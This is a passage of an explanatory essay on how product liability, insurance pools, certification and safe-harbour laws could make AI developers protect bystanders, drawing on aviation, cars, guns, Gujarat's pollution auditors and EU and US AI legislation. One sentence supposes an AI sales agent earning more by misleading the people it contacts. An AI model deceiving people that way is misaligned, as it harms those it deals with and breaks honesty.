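Its effect on safety is less clear. Each operator may have to pay for a competitor's accident, which gives it a reason to watch the others. After Three Mile Island, operators did create an institute to inspect one another's plants, though they also feared that another accident would end public support for nuclear power. But operators owe the same $158 million for a safe reactor as for a dangerous one, so that layer works like the flat premium in the robot example.

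Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers, modelled on the nuclear industry's. In July 2026, 37 authors from insurers, AI companies and research organisations outlined a similar pool for AI. A developer would cover about the first $500 million of losses through private arrangements, and an industry fund in the low tens of billions of dollars would cover losses above that. CSIS wants Congress to prepare federal support that would be used only after both layers run out.

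Copying the pool would be difficult because there are few leading developers. If five of them shared a $20 billion fund equally, each would owe $4 billion, compared with $158 million for a reactor. They might have to find the money just after a disaster had driven customers away from all of them. If each death cost $10 million, the fund would cover only 2,000 deaths.

CSIS also points out that a reactor accident happens in one known place under one regulator, while a faulty model could cause losses in thousands of businesses. Congress would have to define in advance what counts as a single AI catastrophe. Otherwise lawyers could spend years arguing about whether the fund should pay.

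Losses above the last layer would fall on victims or taxpayers. If taxpayers cover them free of charge, developers get a subsidy that is worth most to those taking the biggest risks. The government could instead charge each developer according to its risk, but officials would face the same shortage of data as private insurers.

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds to raise more private money. Investors put up the money in advance and earn interest, but lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. Unlike a developer's future profits, this money would still be there after the disaster. The bonds would also reward safety if investors demanded higher interest from more dangerous developers, but investors would have to be able to tell which developers those were.

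## Whether product liability has made products safer for people who did not buy them

Damages and insurance premiums protect bystanders only if companies respond to them, and Ball doubts that they do. American manufacturers have faced product liability in roughly its modern form since the 1960s, but most of the evidence on its effects concerns people who bought or used the product.

### The dispute over liability to customers

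Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that letting customers sue manufacturers often costs more than it is worth. Customers avoid products they believe to be dangerous, and regulators already require many safety features, so only the additional safety can be credited to liability. Polinsky and Shavell expect liability to add least for widely sold products such as cars and drugs, because journalists and regulators watch these products closely. Lawsuits also carry the high legal costs that Shavell had already pointed out.

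The evidence against a safety effect comes mainly from the 1970s and 1980s, when product lawsuits multiplied. If lawsuits prevent accidents, accident rates should have fallen faster. Robert Martin found that liability cost the makers of small aircraft $24 million in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, yet the long decline in fatal accidents slowed. Richard Manning studied the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, whose manufacturers faced an average of two suits a year at the end of the 1970s and 217 a year in the mid-1980s. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

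John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on motor vehicle deaths between 1950 and 1988. He also examined five safety problems in detail, including the exploding fuel tank of the Ford Pinto. He concluded that bad publicity and regulators would eventually have produced each improvement without lawsuits, though lawsuits sometimes sped it up.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, reply that these studies compare strong liability with weaker liability. Careless manufacturers could be sued throughout the period, so the studies can't show how safe products would be if nobody could sue. They also consider aircraft and vaccines unusual, because much of what makes a plane safe is also needed for it to fly, and vaccine makers have few alternative designs to choose from.

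Goldberg and Zipursky prefer a 1983 study in which George Eads and Peter Reuter interviewed executives at large companies. It found that product liability influenced design decisions more than regulation or reputation did, although executives often couldn't tell what the courts wanted. Lawsuits also give journalists and regulators information, so some of the pressure that Polinsky and Shavell attribute to the market may come from the courts.

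In their rejoinder, *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) point out that they never proposed ending liability for all widely sold products. They add, fairly, that their critics cite no study in which product liability reduced accident rates. But this does not answer Goldberg and Zipursky's main objection, because a study comparing more lawsuits with fewer is a poor guide to what would happen with none.

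### Does the argument change for strangers?

Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the case for liability is stronger when the victims are strangers rather than customers, for the reason Shavell gave with the exploding petrol tanker. A pizza parlour loses business if its food poisons customers, but people will probably keep buying its pizza if its delivery vans hit pedestrians. The price of the pizza also won't reflect those injuries unless the parlour is liable for them.

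They support this with the Exxon Valdez oil spill of March 1989. Exxon's revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the spill to $23.6 billion in the next. This is weak evidence, since an oil company's revenue depends heavily on the price of oil and could have risen even if some drivers had stopped buying from Exxon. The pizza example is more convincing because it explains why customers wouldn't react.

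Goldberg and Zipursky say little about bystanders. They note that keeping liability for injuries to strangers makes sense only if liability encourages safety, and they ask how a court would decide who counts as a bystander. One of their examples shows the difficulty. A child bites into a nail in a sandwich made with tuna her grandfather bought. She paid for nothing, but her grandfather will surely change brands. The market's response depends on whether the buyer cares about the person hurt. A parent who buys a talking toy cares about the child using it, but an employer may never hear from the applicants its hiring software wrongly rejects.

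In the delivery robot example, $40,000 of precautions halve a 1% yearly risk of injury. If the victim would be a member of the restaurant's staff and the robot company would lose $9 million of business as a result, the precautions save it $45,000 a year in expected sales, so it buys them even if nobody can sue. If the victim would be a pedestrian and no customer would leave, the precautions protect no sales, and whether the company buys them depends on liability.

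So liability can do more to improve safety for strangers than for customers, but its costs could still exceed its benefits. Polinsky and Shavell say in a footnote that the rest of their analysis, including the high legal costs, also applies to strangers. In the robot example, the precautions bring a net gain of $10,000 a year, but the company still expects to pay $50,000 a year for the remaining injuries. If each dollar of compensation requires another dollar in legal expenses, those expenses are also $50,000 a year, five times the gain.

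That comparison makes liability look worse than it is. Lawyers' costs probably take a smaller share of a $10 million claim than of an average one, and under negligence a careful company should face fewer successful claims. The comparison also gives no value to compensation, which matters to an injured pedestrian. But it does show that even if the market won't protect strangers, that alone doesn't justify lawsuits, because a safety rule requiring the same precautions might cost less.

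The market's effect on strangers also depends on the feature being sold. Better brakes on a delivery vehicle protect the restaurant's food as well as pedestrians, so customers may pay for them. Customers may also pay for a higher top speed because it gets dinner delivered sooner, even though it makes a collision worse. Many AI products involve the second kind of choice. For example, an AI sales agent may earn more by misleading the people it contacts.

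### What happened when aircraft makers became harder to sue

A 1994 law provides a cleaner test of liability's effect than the growth of lawsuits in the 1970s. Small planes last for decades, and their manufacturers could be sued over aircraft they had built in the 1930s. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes and Piper went bankrupt. The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* then barred most suits against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old.

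In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) studied how the age limit on manufacturers' liability affected accidents. Manufacturers were no longer liable for older planes but remained liable for newer ones, so the study compared the change in each group's accident rate, allowing for age, model and national trends. Tabarrok reported the main result in a 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*: ending the manufacturer's liability reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6%.

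In their working paper, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) put the reduction at about 11%. They followed 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003, deliberately including many that had crashed and adjusting for this. They found a similar drop when they looked only at planes that turned 18 after the law passed. When they reran the analysis as if the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should if the law caused the drop. A narrower comparison of planes aged 17 and 19 gave a drop of about 15%, but it wasn't statistically significant.

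The reason seems to be that owners and pilots became more careful once they could no longer expect the manufacturer to pay. They retired old planes sooner, flew less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts, file flight plans and have their planes inspected. Some of the details are doubtful. In the working paper, Helland and Tabarrok found that minor accidents almost vanished, but they thought this effect was too large to be believed.

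The manufacturers had designed the planes in the study at least 18 years earlier and could do little to change them. This makes the study a good test of how owners behave, but it can't show whether liability leads manufacturers to design safer planes. It therefore doesn't establish that suing manufacturers makes products more dangerous.

It doesn't test liability to bystanders either, because Congress left that liability unchanged. The act still allows a claim for anyone who "was not aboard the aircraft" at the time of the accident. If an old Cessna crashes into a house, the family inside can sue Cessna for a defect even though the pilot's family can't. Polinsky and Shavell would draw a similar distinction. People on the ground may still have become safer because pilots flew more carefully.

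The finding about owners applies to businesses that use AI. A restaurant that can recover all its losses from its robot's developer has less reason to avoid overloading the robot. A court can deal with this by making the restaurant pay for injuries it could have prevented. Courts have no similar reason to limit an injured pedestrian's claim, because a pedestrian can't inspect the robot or decide when it goes out.

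There is some evidence that heavy liability made flying more dangerous. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They blame those costs for a 90% fall in sales of new planes, which left pilots flying older ones. They estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some buyers also turned to home-built planes, which crash more often. Liability was probably not the only reason sales fell, since the early 1980s also brought a deep recession and very high interest rates.

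The same could happen with AI. If liability makes driverless cars expensive, people will keep driving themselves for longer, which may be worse for pedestrians. If developers raise prices or restrict their models to avoid lawsuits, some users will download a model and run it themselves. Nobody will monitor what they do with it, and a victim will have little money to collect. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* describes a related problem. If courts are harder on unfamiliar risks, they will discourage a new product that causes a new kind of accident, even if it is safer overall.

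### Lawsuits and car recalls

Lawsuits can also make products safer by uncovering defects. *The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) studied this in recalls that included General Motors' faulty ignition switches and Takata's exploding airbags. According to the Center for Justice & Democracy's *Fact Sheet*, Reynolds found that private lawsuits play a substantive part in recalls. The Center campaigns against limits on lawsuits, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

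Some General Motors cars had ignition switches that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Federal regulators considered an investigation but decided against it. The parents of Brooke Melton, a Georgia woman who died in a 2010 crash, sued the company. An engineer working for their lawyer compared old and new switches and found that General Motors had changed the part without changing its number. The company recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths.

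Well-known recalls can't show how often lawsuits expose defects, because nobody hears about the defects that lawyers and regulators both miss. Bad airbags also mostly endanger people inside the car, whose families know which company made it. Still, exposing defects through lawsuits should help bystanders as much as customers, because one plaintiff with a large loss can reveal a fault that endangers everyone nearby, including people whose own losses are too small to sue over.

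Product liability may work even better for AI than for cars. Many owners never have their recalled cars repaired, whereas a developer can often correct every copy of a model on its own servers at once. But outsiders may find it harder to get evidence of a defect in an AI system. An engineer could buy an old ignition switch from a scrapyard, while the company usually holds the evidence about a chatbot.

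### Cars that protect the people inside them

Cars offer the closest comparison, because a car's design affects both the people who choose it and the people it hits. Customers have rewarded carmakers for protecting occupants, but they have also increasingly bought large vehicles, which are more dangerous to everyone else.

In *The "Arms Race" on American Roads* (2004), Michelle White used a large sample of police-reported crashes and found that people in sport utility vehicles (SUVs), pickup trucks and vans were less likely to die in a collision, but the people they hit were more likely to die. For each fatal crash that the occupants of these large vehicles avoided, White estimated at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving others, including people in smaller cars, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

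A low bonnet tends to hit an adult pedestrian's legs, while a high one hits the chest or head. In *The effect of front-end vehicle height on pedestrian death risk* (2024), Justin Tyndall matched crash reports with vehicle dimensions and found that an extra 10 centimetres at the front raised a struck pedestrian's risk of death by 22%. If the effect compounds, 20 centimetres would raise it by about half. In 2023, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than vehicles with low, sloping fronts.

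Neither study is an experiment, and people who drive pickups may differ from other drivers in ways the crash reports don't record. Tyndall's estimate also covers only the risk of death once a collision has happened, so it leaves out any additional collisions caused by high bonnets blocking drivers' view. Taller vehicles explain only part of the rise in American pedestrian deaths, from about 4,100 in 2009 to more than 7,500 in 2022. Most of these deaths happen in the dark, when lighting and road layout matter too.

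Product liability did not stop manufacturers from making the fronts of their vehicles higher during this period, although many courts had let bystanders sue under it since Elmore. One reason is that the driver is usually the one sued after such a crash, and he is liable only if he drove carelessly. A court considers whether he was speeding or looking at his phone, but not normally whether he should have bought a lower car. His insurance limit may also be far below the damages for a death.

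### Blaming the shape of the car

An injured person can try to sue the manufacturer instead, but early attempts went badly. In Kahn v. Chrysler (1963), a seven-year-old boy rode his bicycle into the sharp tail fin of a parked Dodge. A federal court in Texas held that Chrysler had no duty to make a parked car safe for a child to ride into.

Courts later became more receptive when the plaintiff could identify a particular dangerous feature. In Passwaters v. General Motors (1972), a Buick's decorative wheel covers had blades that stuck out and spun with the wheel, and they cut the leg of a woman on a passing motorcycle. A federal appeals court allowed her claim. Buick's customers would have lost only decoration if the company had left off the blades.

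It is much harder to hold manufacturers liable for a vehicle's size. Howard Latin and Bobby Kasolas argued in *Bad Designs, Lethal Profits* (2002) that manufacturers should have to protect other motorists from their SUVs, but this argument has had little success in court. A verdict against an SUV for being heavy and tall would in effect apply to every vehicle like it, and judges generally leave such decisions to legislators and regulators. Judges may also compare a vehicle only with others of its type. In Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk (1974), people injured in a Volkswagen van complained that its short front gave them little protection, and the appeals court said the van should be compared with other vans. The victims were inside the vehicle, but the same reasoning would protect the maker of a tall pickup from liability if competing pickups were just as tall.

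Melissa Varela was in a stopped car when a Jeep ran into it, killing her four-year-old daughter. Chrysler offered automatic emergency braking on that model as an extra, but this Jeep didn't have it. Varela claimed that it should have been standard. In 2022 Arizona's Supreme Court ruled that federal regulators' decision not to require the technology did not block the claim. The ruling didn't decide whether the Jeep was defective, but it let someone outside the vehicle sue over the lack of a feature that protects others and that the buyer had chosen not to pay for.

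AI claims will probably also fare better when they criticise a specific design choice than when they criticise the product as a whole. The plaintiffs in Benavides criticised identifiable choices, such as letting Autopilot run on an unsuitable road, and won. A claim that a developer should have included a particular safeguard, especially one it already sells to other customers, resembles Varela's. A claim that a model is too capable or too persuasive resembles the complaint about SUVs. Ramakrishnan is right that a court can find the release of a product negligent in itself, but the history of large vehicles suggests that judges will be slow to do so when millions of customers like the product.

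### Europe's rules and America's

A European directive adopted in 2003 required new car models to pass pedestrian-protection tests from October 2005. In these tests, engineers fire dummy heads and legs at the bonnet and bumper and measure the force of the impact. Manufacturers responded with softer bonnets, more space above the engine and, on some models, bonnets that pop up in a crash. Later rules extended the tests to heavier vehicles and required new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians.

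The tests appear to reflect how dangerous cars are to pedestrians in real crashes. Claus Pastor, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, compared crash reports with cars' pedestrian scores in similar consumer tests. In 2013 he reported that people hit by a high-scoring car were about 35% less likely to die than those hit by a low-scoring one. Newer, better-scoring cars may also have better brakes, so the shape and stiffness of the bonnet may not account for all of that difference.

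The United States helped to write an international standard for these tests in 2008 but didn't adopt it. In September 2024 its road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, proposed its own test for head injuries. It expected the rule to save 67 lives a year, but more than a year later the rule was still a proposal. Tyndall estimates that limiting the height of vehicle fronts to 1.25 metres would save 509 lives a year, but the agency didn't propose such a limit.

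American regulators have acted for people outside the car before, though slowly. In 2002 a father in New York reversed his SUV over his two-year-old son, Cameron Gulbransen, whom he couldn't see. In 2008 Congress passed a law named after the boy that led to compulsory rear-view cameras. The regulator missed its 2011 deadline, and the requirement didn't cover every new car until May 2018. The boy's father and several safety groups sued the government over the delay, so lawsuits helped, but in a way that had little to do with damages.

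Europe's pedestrian tests also miss some vehicles, and could come to miss more. Importers can bring in a small number of large American pickups under an approval procedure that skips the tests. In August 2025 the European Union and the United States said they intended to accept each other's car standards. If they do so without exceptions, manufacturers could sell vehicles in Europe that have never passed a pedestrian test.

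Carmakers redesigned bonnets to meet Europe's pedestrian safety tests, which decades of American lawsuits had not made them do. Pedestrian deaths also fell in Europe while they rose in America, but this is weaker evidence that the rules worked, because European cars were already smaller and many cities lowered their speed limits. A similar rule for AI would need a test that predicts real injuries. Engineers know how hard a blow to the head will kill someone, but there is no equally good measure of how likely a chatbot is to encourage a murder.

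### Closing the courts to victims of gun crime

Gun manufacturers faced a wave of lawsuits in the late 1990s, many of them from cities that wanted to recover the cost of shootings. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed with the federal government to add locks to its guns and to control its dealers more closely. In return, the government and some of the cities agreed not to sue it. Gun owners boycotted the company and its sales fell sharply. The following year its British owner sold the company for a small fraction of what it had paid.

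The interests of customers and strangers conflicted much more directly here than in the pizza parlour's case. Smith & Wesson's customers boycotted it for accepting measures meant mainly to protect other people. To be worthwhile, the agreement had to save the company more in litigation than the boycott cost it. Its competitors, which had not signed, gained its customers.

Congress then removed most of the threat of liability with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars most lawsuits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with guns they made or sold. Victims can still sue a dealer who supplied a gun to someone obviously dangerous, or a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns. An owner can also sue if a defective gun blows up in his hand.

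Adames v. Sheahan (2009) shows how far the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act reaches. A thirteen-year-old boy in Illinois found his father's pistol, took out the magazine and thought the gun was unloaded. One round was still in the chamber, and he shot and killed his friend, Josh Adames. Josh's parents argued that Beretta should have fitted a device that stops the pistol from firing without its magazine. This was an ordinary design claim on behalf of a bystander, and it identified a specific alternative design. The Illinois Supreme Court held that the act barred the claim because the shooting was legally a crime, even though the boy hadn't meant to hurt anyone.

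Some victims have received compensation through an exception to the act. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School argued that Remington had marketed its rifle illegally, and the company's insurers paid them $73 million in 2022. New York and several other states have passed laws intended to allow suits under the same exception. But in 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American manufacturers over guns that reached its drug cartels.

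It is hard to tell whether the act led to more deaths, because it took effect across the country on the same day, leaving no group of states to compare, and gun crime rises and falls for many other reasons. Federal product-safety regulators have no power over guns, so liability wasn't an addition to safety rules, as it is with cars. When Congress removed liability, very little was left to make manufacturers consider people who would never buy a gun.

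Congress therefore drew opposite lines in the two industries.

| Who is hurt | Small aircraft more than 18 years old | Gun used in a crime |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, by a defect | Usually can't sue the manufacturer | Can still sue if the defect, not a crime, caused the injury |
| A stranger | Can still sue | Usually can't sue |

A similar choice would arise if legislators gave AI developers a safe harbour. A law modelled on the aircraft act would protect developers from claims by their customers but not by bystanders. It could also copy another exception in that act, which removes protection from a manufacturer that hid relevant safety information from the regulator. A law modelled on the gun act would stop most of the lawsuits over the Suzanne Adams, Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge killings, because the killer in each case used the product. The woman who sued OpenAI over her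 former boyfriend might still have a case, since she says the company kept serving a man it had reason to think was dangerous.

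## When certification protects the public and when it protects the company

Legislators who offer AI developers a safe harbour usually require something in return, most often a certificate that the system is safe. How much that certificate protects a bystander depends on who vouches for it and what they checked.

The standard may come from a government agency, a committee of industry engineers or the certifier itself. An examiner compares the product with the standard, sometimes by testing it and sometimes only by reading the company's documents. The company usually pays for this. The examiner may check again every year or never. A company that fails may lose the right to sell its product, or it may only have to take a logo off the box.

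New drugs in the United States go through an unusually strict form of certification. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets the rules, reviews the manufacturer's trials and can keep the drug off the market. Manufacturers pay the agency fees, which could create a conflict of interest, but they can't take a drug to a more lenient agency if they dislike the FDA's decision. Companies seeking private certification, by contrast, can often look for a more lenient certifier.

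An examiner can also help people whom courts can't. The job applicants suing Workday still lack a comparison of how its software treats older and younger people. An examiner could produce one before any employer used the software, by sending it thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age. No one would first have to lose a job or prove that they would otherwise have got it.

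### Adding a permit to the robot example

When half of valid claims fail, the precautions save the robot company only $25,000 a year and cost $40,000, so it doesn't buy them. Suppose it also needs an operating permit worth $20 million in future profits, and the regulator withdraws the permit after half of all accidents. Each accident then costs the company an average of $10 million in lost profits and $5 million in damages.

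| | Without precautions | With precautions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected damages | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Expected loss from losing the permit | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Total | $150,000 | $75,000 | $75,000 |

The company now buys the precautions and would do so even if nobody could sue, because the permit alone makes them worth $50,000 a year. If lawsuits continue as before, the regulator needs to withdraw the permit after only 15% of accidents for the company to break even.

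The threat also works on a company with few assets. A company with $1 million in the bank can still lose $20 million of future profits, unless it was about to close anyway. The threat can be too strong, since this company would spend up to $75,000 a year to prevent $50,000 of harm. But regulators may hesitate to shut down a business that many people rely on. If a company keeps its certificate whatever happens, r in the formula is zero and the certificate adds nothing to what an accident costs the company.

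### Gaps in the standard and borrowed inspectors

A certification test protects only the people it covers. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. The auditor must compare results by sex, race and ethnicity, but not by age, so a program that rejected everyone over 40 could pass. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. *Null Compliance* (Lucas Wright and colleagues, 2024) found that only 18 of 391 employers had published an audit.

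Another weakness is that regulators often rely on the company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some Boeing employees carry out approval work on its behalf, because they know the aircraft better than officials do. It left them much of the review of the 737 MAX's flight-control software, which contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about how the software worked. When a regulator delegates this work, it depends on the company's employees to report bad news about their employer.

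Using an outside examiner should solve that problem, but it doesn't if the company chooses the examiner and can hire someone else next year.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested what happens when a factory can no longer choose its auditor. The people at risk were bystanders, since anyone living near a factory breathes its smoke whether or not they buy its cloth.

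Since 1996 Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, although auditors needed a new licence every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

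The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. Roughly half carried on as before. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
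- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants that still chose their own auditors, to find out how honest auditors were under the old system. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particles in chimney smoke, including 73% that were only just within it. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as complying.

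Under the new arrangements, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Auditors who worked in both groups at once reported higher pollution at the plants they were assigned to than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come just from picking more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' smoke readings were still just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

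Average pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations. It fell most at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the study, about one plant in ten had its water or electricity cut off at least once. Honest reports might have reduced pollution much less if the regulator had not acted on them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others to work. An auditor given only higher pay, for example, could take it and still sell a favourable report. The researchers also warn that the result may not hold in other industries or countries. Measuring smoke is much easier than measuring whether a chatbot is safe, so a second examiner may be less able to catch a lenient AI auditor.

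The researchers took their findings to Indian agencies and the US Environmental Protection Agency, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015. American states setting up AI audits have so far let developers choose their own auditors.

### Can victims sue the certifier?

An examiner who might have to compensate victims has another reason to be careful. The longest test of this idea concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its customers were clinics and distributors in dozens of countries, and hundreds of thousands of women received the implants.

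The European Union required an outside certifier, called a **notified body**, to approve the manufacturer's quality system. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which approved the system from 1997. TÜV's inspectors announced their visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French health inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, its founder went to prison, and TÜV was the most obvious defendant with money.

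Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for 40,000 euros. She argued that TÜV would have uncovered the fraud if it had made unannounced visits or checked PIP's purchase records. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to do either, but had to investigate if there was evidence of a problem. It left the conditions for claiming damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV had no reason for suspicion. In a 2020 case, the same court accepted that the rules on notified bodies exist partly to protect patients, so a body that breaks them can be liable.

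A French court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court overturned that reversal in 2018. In 2021 an appeals court in Paris found that TÜV had been negligent. TÜV has maintained that PIP deceived it and that its job was to assess PIP's quality system, not to test implants.

Victims can sue a certifier, but mainly for doing its assigned job badly. If that job is only to read documents, a certifier can do it properly and still miss a dangerous product. EU rules adopted in 2017 expanded the job for medical device certifiers, called notified bodies, which must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years.

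In an American court, a pedestrian might have a harder time than these patients. In Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. She claimed she had relied on the seal. A pedestrian hit by a delivery robot has never seen its certificate, so they would have to argue that the certifier had taken on a duty to protect people in the street.

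### Approval as a defence

Approval can also protect the manufacturer. Charles Riegel was injured in 1996 when a balloon catheter made by Medtronic burst during heart treatment. The FDA had approved the catheter for sale after an in-depth review. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law therefore barred his state-law claims about the catheter's safety.

The same court had ruled the opposite way in 1996 on a pacemaker that came to market by a quicker route, in which the FDA mainly checked that it resembled an older device. The distinction makes some sense, because a jury would be repeating a public agency's work if the agency had already weighed a device's dangers against its benefits. When the agency has only compared the device with an older one, a lawsuit may be the first time anyone examines the danger closely.

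Even a thorough review can miss a fault that appears after years of use, and a patient injured by it may then have no claim. In Shavell's model, lawsuits make up for a safety standard that is too lax for the most dangerous companies, but they cannot do so if meeting the standard rules out a lawsuit.

### Self-assessment under Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the system behind PIP's approval to **high-risk AI systems**. These include software used to choose job applicants, grade exams, assess people's creditworthiness or identify them by their faces. Before selling such a system, its provider must show through a **conformity assessment** that the system meets the act's requirements, including those on data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The provider must also manage risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. This duty covers the job applicant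 as well as the employer who pays for the software.

In seven of the eight areas the act lists, though, including employment, the provider does the assessment itself, with no outside body involved. It checks its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. In the eighth area, biometrics, it can do the same if it fully follows recognised European standards, but otherwise it needs a notified body. AI that controls safety in a product such as a lift or medical device generally goes through that product's existing procedure, which often involves an outside examiner.

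The act's drafters said they chose self-assessment as a starting point because existing certifiers had little experience with AI. A bad outside examiner might also have been worse than none if companies could have used its approval to deflect blame. But self-assessment removes even the weak check that Gujarat had before the experiment, when a separate firm had to sign the report.

Oversight after certification therefore matters more. Providers must monitor their systems and report serious incidents. National authorities can demand the documents, order a system off the market and impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the rules, including an applicant who never had a contract with the provider, can complain to the authority. But the applicant first has to suspect a violation, and the authority needs people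 who can understand the documents.

A self-assessment doesn't give the company immunity in court. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, breaking the act's safety rules can count against a company, but a CE mark doesn't prove that its product is safe. That helps an injured pedestrian but not a rejected job applicant, because the directive doesn't cover the applicant's losses.

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, largely because the technical standards weren't ready. A hiring program on the market before the December 2027 date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly.

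### How California's liability shield disappeared

American legislators have been more willing to consider immunity. State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced California's SB 813 in 2025. The original version would have had the state's attorney general choose private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

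The California Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described what this could mean for a pedestrian. A company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. The family can't sue the company or the developer, and the only penalty in the bill is that the certifier may lose its official status.

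The committee also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. The attorney general would have had to decide whether certifiers were independent of the industry, but each certifier would have audited its own independence. Consumer groups and technology trade associations both opposed the bill. The trade associations complained that its terms were vague and that it kept industry out of the certifying bodies.

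McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. Any contrary evidence that the court accepted could overcome it. The presumption would have weakened bystanders' claims much less than the defence, and so protected developers much less. Someone who sues for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, and a presumption about care has little bearing on a claim that the product was defective.

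The bill stalled in 2025, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. The version histories in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that legislators removed the presumption when they rewrote the bill around a state commission, and later dropped the commission too. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the remaining bill on 9 September 2026.

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for official "independent verification organizations". Companies don't have to use one. If someone sues, an audit that followed the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, so a jury can hear that a robot passed and still decide that it was dangerous. The assessed company may pay its assessor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out paying for a pass, but Gujarat's auditors were lenient without such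 payments because they wanted the plant's business again the following year.

Fathom has also promoted verification elsewhere. According to Fathom (2026), Virginia ordered a study of the idea in April. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot programme, which Fathom also welcomed.

### Illinois and the published safety plan

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would require even less than a certificate. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026), the developer of a highly capable model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before releasing the model. Critical harms are the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage.

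OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Munis reported in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (2026) that nothing in the bill would have enforced the safety plan. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusual test for liability when an activity is very dangerous, because companies often have to pay for harm from such activities even when nobody was at fault. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible".

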